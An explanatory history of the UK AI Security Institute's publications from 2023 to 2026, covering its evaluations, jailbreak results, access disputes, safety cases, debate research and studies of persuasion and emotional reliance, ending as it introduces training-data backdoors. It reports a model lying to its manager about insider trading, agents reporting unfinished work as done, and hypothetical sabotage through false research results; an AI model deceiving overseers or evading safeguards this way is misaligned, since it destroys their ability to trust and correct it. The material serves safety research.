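# Publications of the UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

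## 2023 to May 2024: from a taskforce to the first published tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), that researches the risks of advanced AI. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and publishes some of its findings. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its current name in February 2025. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. This is the background to a dispute in 2024 and the interruption of access in 2026.

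Most of AISI's publications report evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, AISI asks a model questions and marks the answers. Others test an agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a multi-step task on its own. A score means little without a comparison, so AISI often gives human specialists the same test and calls their score the expert baseline. AISI also tests safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. An input that makes the model help anyway is called a jailbreak.

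### The Taskforce

Ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and in June appointed as its chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a body with an initial £100 million in funding, modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

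Hogarth wrote his progress reports like a start-up founder updating investors. In the first, dated 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that when he arrived, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had a combined 50 years of experience. In the second report, dated 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) claimed 150 years. Combined experience is an odd measure of progress, and neither report contains a test result to compare it with. Still, hiring was the bottleneck because the government could not match AI companies' salaries, as Hogarth admitted.

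Outside groups filled many of the gaps. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners, including the security firm Trail of Bits and the think tank RAND. Among the others, ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether models could act and replicate on their own, and Apollo Research studied deceptive behaviour in models.

Hogarth argued that government should do this work because a neutral third party had to build the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set the body up, was still using the phrase in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT also argued that outsiders had no way to verify the companies' own tests, which followed no common standard, and that tests touching national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The national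 security argument is the hardest to answer, because a good private auditor could in principle deal with the others. The claim of neutrality is open to some doubt, though, because DSIT promised in the same paper that the new body would help drive adoption of advanced AI in Britain.

### The Bletchley discussion paper

Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government published a discussion paper to inform the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), with a disclaimer that it was not government policy. The paper sorted the risks into misuse, societal harms and loss of control, and the confidence of its claims varied greatly among them.

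Its firmest claims were about misuse, where it said frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. Models' help in cyber security was still limited because they often made mistakes, but officials expected it to grow. They thought defence might lag at first, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. On biological and chemical weapons, they reported that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. They also conceded that nobody yet knew whether a model gave a would-be attacker more help than a web search would, because existing studies had not controlled for web search.

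Bias was the best documented of the societal harms. Models reproduced stereotypes from their training data, and deleting attributes such as race or gender from the data generally did not remove the bias, because models inferred them from names and places. Officials called the risk to the information environment significant and its long-term consequences highly uncertain. They also regarded the effect on jobs as uncertain and thought policy could shape it.

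The paper hedged its claims about loss of control more than any others. It described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or better, and then find it hard to take them back. Or a system might itself act to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. Officials judged that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk. Many experts thought the likelihood very low, while many others thought a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was a real possibility. The paper called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". An intelligence-based annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, expected AI to amplify existing risks by 2025 more than to create wholly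 new ones.

The government's case for creating a testing body came with serious doubts about how much tests can establish. Safety evaluation was ad hoc, with no established standards. Users kept discovering abilities that pre-release tests had missed, and better prompts or tools could cheaply improve a model's performance after testing ended.

### What AISI took on, and what it declined

Sunak launched AISI at the summit. DSIT said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Annual funding would stay at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided it was still needed.

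Three months later AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) filled in the method. It listed four techniques:

- automated question sets, which are broad and shallow and show where to dig
- red-teaming, in which experts spend time probing a model and trying to break its safeguards
- human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model against what they can do with existing tools such as web search
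- agent evaluations.

The uplift studies were meant to fill the gap in evidence acknowledged in the discussion paper. AISI's testing covered misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The misuse category had narrowed since November. DSIT's early list had included large-scale disinformation and persuasion as well as weapons and hacking, but AISI now limited its misuse work to chemistry, biology and cyber attacks.

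AISI could not test every model, so it chose which to test by estimating how likely each was to have harmful capabilities. It based these estimates on two rough proxies, the amount of computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. It kept its detailed methods confidential to prevent anyone from gaming them, and said it would publish only some of its results.

According to both documents, AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Given the state of the science, this was the honest position. It was also a comfortable one, because AISI could never wrongly certify a system as safe. But it leaves readers with a score and no indication of what score would have been bad enough to matter.

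AISI's February paper also summarised some of the demonstrations shown at Bletchley, which AISI warned were never meant as robust research. Language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In a test of bias, a model gave career advice to an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. It suggested "diplomat" 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent. When they were less affluent, it suggested "diplomat" 13% of the time and "historian" 74%. Apollo Research put a model in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, placed it under pressure and gave it an illegal tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. This was a single constructed scenario, and AISI did not draw conclusions from it about how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

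### Inspect, the testing software

To run evaluations at scale, AISI wrote its own software, Inspect, and released it under an open-source licence in spring 2024. Akin Gump's *The UK AI Safety Institute Launches New AI Safety Platform* (2024) dates the public announcement to 10 May and notes that no state-backed body had previously released such a platform for wider use.

An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset is a list of problems, each usually paired with a target answer. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. It may be a single question or a long loop in which the model uses tools. The scorer compares the model's answer with the target.

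One example is a "capture the flag" challenge, a standard exercise in computer security courses that AISI used that spring. The dataset entry holds the instructions, a file, and the target, a string of text (the "flag") hidden where only someone who solves the puzzle will find it. The solver gives the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and lets it work until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. The scorer checks whether the submitted string matches the flag. Testers like these puzzles because scoring them requires no judgement.

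AISI allowed three attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a pass. This rule can make a model look much more capable than a single attempt would. If the attempts are independent, a model that finds a given flag on 30% of single tries fails all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so it passes about 66% of the time.

AISI has kept building on Inspect. Its blog lists a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024, a toolkit for running agents in sealed-off environments in August 2025, and a method for analysing transcripts and a companion tool, Inspect Scout, in February 2026. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its own evaluations.

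### The May 2024 results

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, the day before the second AI summit opened in Seoul. In *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*, AISI (2024) reported on five language models already in public use, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models are long obsolete, and the results are now of interest mainly as a baseline and as a record of AISI's methods.

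The cyber test used 83 public flag-finding challenges written for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 that AISI's experts had written privately. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set, they could sometimes reverse-engineer a program but made no progress on any other type of problem. Because public challenges and their solutions may appear in a model's training data, AISI included the private set as a check. Scores on it were comparable, so leaked answers probably did not explain the results.

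The models wrote free-text answers to over 600 private questions in chemistry and biology. Human experts with PhDs or relevant work experience answered some of the same questions, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most models did about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than the experts did, and Green was slightly weaker. Purple beat the experts on some questions that called for research ideas. On questions about lab robots, models sometimes invented software functions.

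The phrase that was widely repeated, "PhD-level", rested on a comparison with few human experts. Two experts answered the basic biology questions, three answered the advanced chemistry questions, and another three answered the questions on automating biology. Only advanced biology had a larger group, with 11 experts who each answered a subset of the questions. The marking was also less reliable than in the cyber test, because another language model did it. That model almost never passed an answer that humans had failed, but it disagreed with them about what deserved partial credit. AISI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human graders scored 0.8 with one another and 0.52 with the model. The questions also tested only knowledge, and making something in a laboratory takes more than that.

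AISI graded agent tasks by how long a human software expert would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, took under an hour. Long ones, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks. The models often planned a long task well, but then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes, and sometimes treated unfinished steps as complete. AISI's set-up may have caused some of the shortfall. On GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, the software it wrapped around the models scored 25%, against 32% for the best available.

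The safeguard results were the most worrying. AISI put harmful questions to the models, first directly and then with relatively basic jailbreaks. Most models refused most of the direct questions, though Green complied with up to 28% of the private set. With the jailbreaks, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, which suggests that jailbreaking did not make the models less capable. These results cover four models and exclude Yellow, which is also missing from the agent tests, along with Red.

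Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that the colours concealed which models AISI had tested and whether it had been given the latest versions. Readers could not tell whose safeguards were weakest, or whether a business was using the model that complied with 28% of harmful questions unprompted. Outside researchers could not repeat a test or compare a later model from the same company. AISI did send each developer detailed findings on its own models, so the developers learned the most, but they also had the least interest in publicising the results.

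The capability findings soon became outdated. According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. By spring 2026 AISI was testing models that could complete a simulated attack on a network from start to finish.

### The dispute over access

All five models in the May update were already public. AISI's founders had wanted it to see models before release, but the press reported that spring that it mostly had not.

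In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give UK researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. In spring 2024, Politico reported that the arrangement had largely failed. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, only Google DeepMind had shared models before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI a chance to test it first. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

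The government's account was more positive. In February, AISI said that pre-deployment testing was under way. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same day as the May results, Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed" and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. He did not name the model or the companies.

The Commons science and technology committee said it was "concerned" by the suggestions and that, if true, they would undermine AISI's mission, Computer Weekly reported. It wanted the government to confirm which models AISI had tested. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee also asked for the names of any developers that had refused, in breach of what they had agreed at Bletchley. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body studying AI's effects on society, said in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open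 San Francisco branch* that a voluntary system could not secure effective access.

Whether the companies broke their word depends on which document they are held to. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's joint statement from Bletchley, lists ten companies, including Meta, as recognising the importance of working with governments on testing. It says the tests that the UK government and its guests had in mind "should be conducted before and after" deployment, a principle a company could endorse without owing AISI access to any particular model. The chair's summary of the summit is much stronger. In it, the UK government wrote that the parties had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. DSIT's founding paper treated the matter as unfinished. The June pledge had been made to the Taskforce, and DSIT wrote that it "will seek" the same access for AISI.

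Hogarth's account and the press report can both be true, since he claimed that one model was tested before release and the report said that one company had cooperated. It is unclear from the record whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made the June pledge, refused outright or never agreed on terms. Meta was not among the three companies in Sunak's June announcement, so the case against it rests only on the Bletchley summit.

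Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that by November 2024 officials were saying AISI had tested 16 models in its first year, one of them from OpenAI. The figure does not show how many of those models were tested before release, so it does not settle the point the MPs raised either. That same month, AISI published its first results for a named model that it had tested before launch, a model from Anthropic.

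## June 2024 to June 2025: joint tests, safety cases and a new name

Access improved somewhat in the summer of 2024. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, it announced that AISI had tested a near-final version before launch. AISI had passed its results to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), its counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that AISI's access had probably been shallow, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. It also argued that testers with shallow access could miss dangers that users would later find. AISI's blog lists no results from the test that might show how deep its access was.

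### Two named models

That November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on an upgraded version of the same model, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published another on OpenAI's o1, 13 days after its launch. Each institute ran its own tests, and both developers received early findings before release.

The Sonnet tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards, and the o1 tests covered the same areas except safeguards. The institutes compared both models with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and the June version of Sonnet, and also compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet. They did not run every test on every comparison model.

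| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber tasks, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber tasks, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US cyber tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| US machine learning | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

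The UK cyber set had 47 flag-finding challenges, 32 of them private. Specialists graded each challenge by the skill it required, using levels such as technical non-expert (such as a software engineer with no security background) and apprentice (one to three years of professional security experience). The US set had 40 challenges from public competitions. In the cyber rows, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, a more lenient test than the three attempts AISI allowed in May. The machine-learning score measures how far a model improved another AI model, on a scale from no improvement (0%) to the best human result (100%).

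The upgraded Sonnet was clearly better at general reasoning, but few of its other gains exceeded the margin of error. o1's best result was on the US cyber tasks. The error bars on the 45% and 35% averages overlap, so the results on individual challenges are better evidence of a real difference. All the models faced the same 40 challenges, and o1 solved every one that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that no other model did.

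The upgraded Sonnet took many of the same tests for both reports. Its apprentice score rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, and its machine-learning score fell from 57% to 49%. These shifts are about as large as most of the gaps between models in the table. UK AISI counted 14 apprentice tasks in November and 13 in December, and US AISI changed the number and length of attempts. The institutes also printed two apprentice scores for o1, 46% in the summary and 36% in the results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, updated in February 2025, gives 36%. That figure is also odd, since five tasks out of 13 would be 38% and four would be 31%.

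Naming the models mattered most for the safeguard results, because a business could tell that a weakness was in a product it might be using and that it remained after an upgrade. AISI had used a publicly known strategy to write an attack for the June version of Sonnet, and the attack worked unchanged on the upgraded model. The upgraded model complied with 78% of one set of harmful questions on a single attempt and 98% within five. AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker. It had found much the same in May for four models, which it identified only by colour.

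AISI had published chemistry and biology scores for the unnamed models in May, but it withheld its biology findings on both Sonnet and o1, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time". The only public biology results for these two models are therefore from US AISI's multiple-choice tests. With software tools, the upgraded Sonnet slightly outperformed human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading tables and was well behind on laboratory protocols. o1 did about as well as the best of the other models.

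The institutes described their access to each model only as "limited" and did not give the number of days. They also spent far less on each task than a human specialist would have cost, so a better-funded user might get more out of the same model. The o1 results are particularly likely to be too low because the early version the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. On one group of tasks it scored 24%, while o1-preview scored 73%. It also lacked some of the mitigations planned for release. Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release.

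### Testing with other countries

Through its work with other governments, AISI was also learning how much small choices in method could change a score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), issued in San Francisco that November, lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

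Three of them, the UK, US and Singapore institutes, had already run a pilot, reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests. On school maths problems, the model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore's run and 96.4% in the US run. The teams compared code and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 in the UK run and 82.7 in the US run, where the institute had written more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step. These were easy tests with clear right answers, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement on harder ones.

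Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them in ten languages on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models (models that anyone can download). In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with a gap of no more than roughly 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In languages including Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few human annotators.

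The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. It had two strands, and Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In the first, the user asks for something harmful. In the second, the request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains a malicious instruction. In the third, the request is innocent but easy to carry out unsafely, such as a request to post a batch of messages when one contains a password.

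In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier exercise on conversations, the highest rates had reached about 99%. Part of the drop may be unrelated to safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on the third kind of task, if it could not work the tools. The two AI models used as judges disagreed with human annotators in 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient.

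AISI led the cyber strand, which was about how to run such tests. Doubling the text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes, though AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The teams also found that the agents had run into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but someone looking only at the scores would have attributed every failure to the models.

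The US is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, though Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as present at the network's directors' meeting in July 2025. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two posts, from February and July 2026, on the network's efforts to agree best practice for evaluations.

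### The inability argument

Even with better tests, a developer would still need to work out how low a model must score to be safe enough to release. AISI approached this problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them.

In November 2024, AISI published a template for the simplest kind, an inability argument, which rests on the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set it out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), using cyber attacks as their example. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down in four steps:

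1. List the risk models, meaning the ways the model could lead to serious harm. One might be a criminal with little training who uses it to break into a hospital's network.
2. For each risk model, choose proxy tasks that can stand in for the real attack, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice system.
3. Decide how to test the model on those tasks, including what tools it gets, how many attempts, and whether a person helps.
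4. Run the tests and compare the results with a threshold set in advance.

The argument then follows the list in reverse order. The model failed the proxy tasks even with good tools and plenty of attempts. The tasks were no harder than the real attack, so the model could not have carried out the attack or helped much with it. The listed attacks cover everything serious, so the risk is acceptable.

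The o1 tests show how each step can fail. A model that uses its tools badly may fail a task it could otherwise do, which undermines the third step. Only two of AISI's 47 cyber tasks were at expert level, so the set provided little evidence about attacks that experts might make with a model's help. The first step is the hardest to defend, because no test can show that a list of dangers is complete.

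The template is useful because it makes a developer write these assumptions down, so others can challenge them. But it only works while models keep failing the proxy tasks. If a model fails an easy proxy, that is good evidence that it can't carry out the real attack. Passing shows very little, because the real attack may be much harder. A developer whose model passes can write harder tasks, but these help only until a later model passes them too. The upgraded Sonnet was already solving 90% of the non-expert tasks in the month the template came out.

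A developer in that position needs a different argument, such as that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model. AISI published an example of a safety case of this kind in May 2025. It also worked on control, which means limiting and monitoring a model so that it cannot do serious damage even if it tries.

### Debate and the problem of honesty

The remaining option is to argue that the model would not try to cause harm. The alignment team works on this problem, and draws heavily on an idea from AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. In 2018, when he was at OpenAI, Irving and two colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, such as a human, decides which one won. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

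Irving and his colleagues supported this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears from one untrusted adviser can reliably settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof that the judge can check. With two debaters who both argue perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins certain board games under perfect play. But arguing perfectly may take more computation than any real system has.

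Buhl, Pfau and colleagues built a safety case on this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagine an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, where it could sabotage the work by reporting false results. Their argument that it would not do so has four premises:

- training has made the agent good at the debate game
- an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest
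- it stays about as honest once deployed, because training continues
- the setting can tolerate some errors.

The case focuses on honesty because a dishonest system could hide any other problem from the people checking it. The fourth premise limits where the argument applies. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* explains that continued training keeps a system honest only on average, so any single answer could still be false. That may be tolerable for research that others will check, but not where one false answer could cause a disaster.

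The second premise faces a known problem called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number has no divisors other than itself and 1, and supports this by splitting the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claiming that each contains none. Its honest opponent can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, which means at least one of the 1,000 claims is false. To say which one, it would have to find a divisor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The judge sees an orderly argument and an opponent who cannot point to the error. In general, a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument that would take an honest one exponentially longer to refute.

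Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and does not have to identify which one is false. The prover can dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate then moves down to that claim. If the prover cannot locate the error either, it will struggle to find estimates worth disputing, so it gains little by hiding the flaw.

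They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The divisor argument is unstable. Its conclusion is certain if all 1,000 claims are certain, but if each claim is only 99.9% likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true falls to about 37%. The protocol protects against misleading unstable arguments partly by not relying on them, so it gives no guarantee for a true claim that has only an unstable argument to support it.

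The rest of the safety case rests on assumptions. Nobody has shown that the questions that matter in AI research have stable arguments. The theorem describes what good players can achieve, and real training might fall well short of that if a model never tries the better strategies. The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the simplest claims, which may not hold if people make systematic errors. AISI acknowledged these gaps in its agenda, which also left open whether debate measurably improves performance and whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice. The safety case is best read as a list of conditions that would have to hold, and AISI later funded outside researchers to work on such problems through its Alignment Project.

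### From Safety to Security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. DSIT said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and AISI would work more closely with defence and national security bodies.

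Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's remit and risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed. Kyle had already said in the announcement that the institute's work would not change. Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

The research agenda that AISI published in May 2025 supports the critics on bias. It names six areas of risk, and neither bias nor free speech is among them:

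- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which means scientific abilities that could also serve to cause harm
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence.

Kyle's assurance does not hold for bias, because at Bletchley in 2023 the government had shown a model giving different career advice to richer and poorer teenagers. But AISI gave up little, since neither the May 2024 results nor the two joint reports included a test for bias, and its blog lists no later post devoted to the subject.

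The agenda still included harms to society, despite the wider fear that AISI would abandon them. Societal resilience, a new programme for 2025, covered matters such as overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs, and harm to people's health from unreliable answers. The work on human influence included emotional attachment to chatbots and political manipulation. A biased hiring tool might fall under societal resilience, but AISI did not give it as an example.

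The evidence supports Hogarth's claim better than Kyle's. The criminal misuse team was new, but AISI had already written questions about crime in consultation with the Home Office and tested Sonnet on them in 2024. AISI also remained concerned about loss of control after it put "security" in its name. It devoted long sections of the agenda to autonomous systems and alignment, and said it wanted methods that would keep AI systems honest as they advanced to superintelligence. It had also built more than 80 automated cyber tests and planned to add simulated company networks. It gave no details on dual-use science.

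## July to December 2025: large studies, research funding and the Frontier AI Trends Report

Until mid-2025 AISI had mostly published tests of models. In the second half of the year it also published large experiments on the people who use them, following up on the interest in human influence set out in its May agenda. The first addressed the common worry that chatbots would misinform voters.

### Chatbots and voters

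*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them before the vote to research politics or current affairs, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The 13% depends on the wording of the question, since only 9% of respondents named chatbots when they listed their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, while 54% named television.

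The researchers then ran experiments to test how this affects people's knowledge. In the first, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They researched two of the four topics, with some people using a chatbot and the rest a search engine, then rated all the statements again. Research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the choice of tool made almost no difference. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

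The finding of "almost no difference" is good evidence against a large harm, but weaker evidence that chatbots and search are equal. The gain from research was 0.26 on the study's statistical scale, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from –0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore be about a third worse than search or 50% better. The usual test of equivalence requires the whole range to fall inside a zone that researchers fix in advance as negligible. Luettgau and colleagues wrote that their range enclosed the zone, which is the reverse of what the test requires.

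In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. But the persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so pushes towards true and false beliefs may have cancelled out in the average. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concluded that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", while noting that it covered one country, one election and a handful of models.

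### What makes a chatbot persuasive

AISI's largest study of the year gave more cause for concern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The study covered 707 issues, and the model was instructed to persuade the participant of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. *Science* published the final version in December.

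Larger models and messages tailored to the individual, the focus of much of the public worry about persuasive AI, increased persuasion only slightly. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the participant added 0.4. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, or by 27%. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in Science that training aimed at persuasion raised it by as much as 51%. With such training, an open model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a company's safeguards on its largest models would not stop someone from using a small one this way.

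The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another AI system whose ratings they validated against professional fact-checkers, and rated 81% as accurate. Accuracy was lower when GPT-4o's March 2025 version was instructed to use information, at 62% compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

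When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing, so falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. More likely, people respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes 25 claims in one conversation probably gets more of them wrong.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift produced by GPT-4o remained. But the participants were paid volunteers on a survey site, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Few people may choose to argue about politics with a machine for that long. Someone who asks a chatbot their own question, as in the voter study, is also in a different position from someone it is trying to persuade.

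### Emotional reliance

While the persuasion experiments covered single conversations, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of talking to a chatbot over several weeks. In the study, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how friendly it was by changing the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text internally. They found a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding the pattern made the model warm and inclined to talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant got one of five settings, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation for comparison.

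On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. Attachment rose over the same period. People who had the warm versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and this grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary reluctance to see something end. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social wellbeing.

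Before the trial began, the same 2,028 people answered a survey about their habits. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives the 33% figure as "over a third" of UK citizens, although it is just under a third. Enock and Margetts later found in *Large language models in the UK* that 31% of regular users turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support. Their figure is a share of users and AISI's is a share of all adults, so the two surveys cannot show a trend.

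AISI also monitored an online forum for users of Character.AI, a companion app, during service outages. In one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many of them described anxiety or disrupted sleep. People who post during an outage are probably the most attached users, so the posts show that some users depend strongly on the app, but not how common this is.

### Poisoned training data

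In October AISI turned from studying users to studying training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could post documents there that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular phrase. Ordinary tests would probably miss it because testers do not know the phrase.

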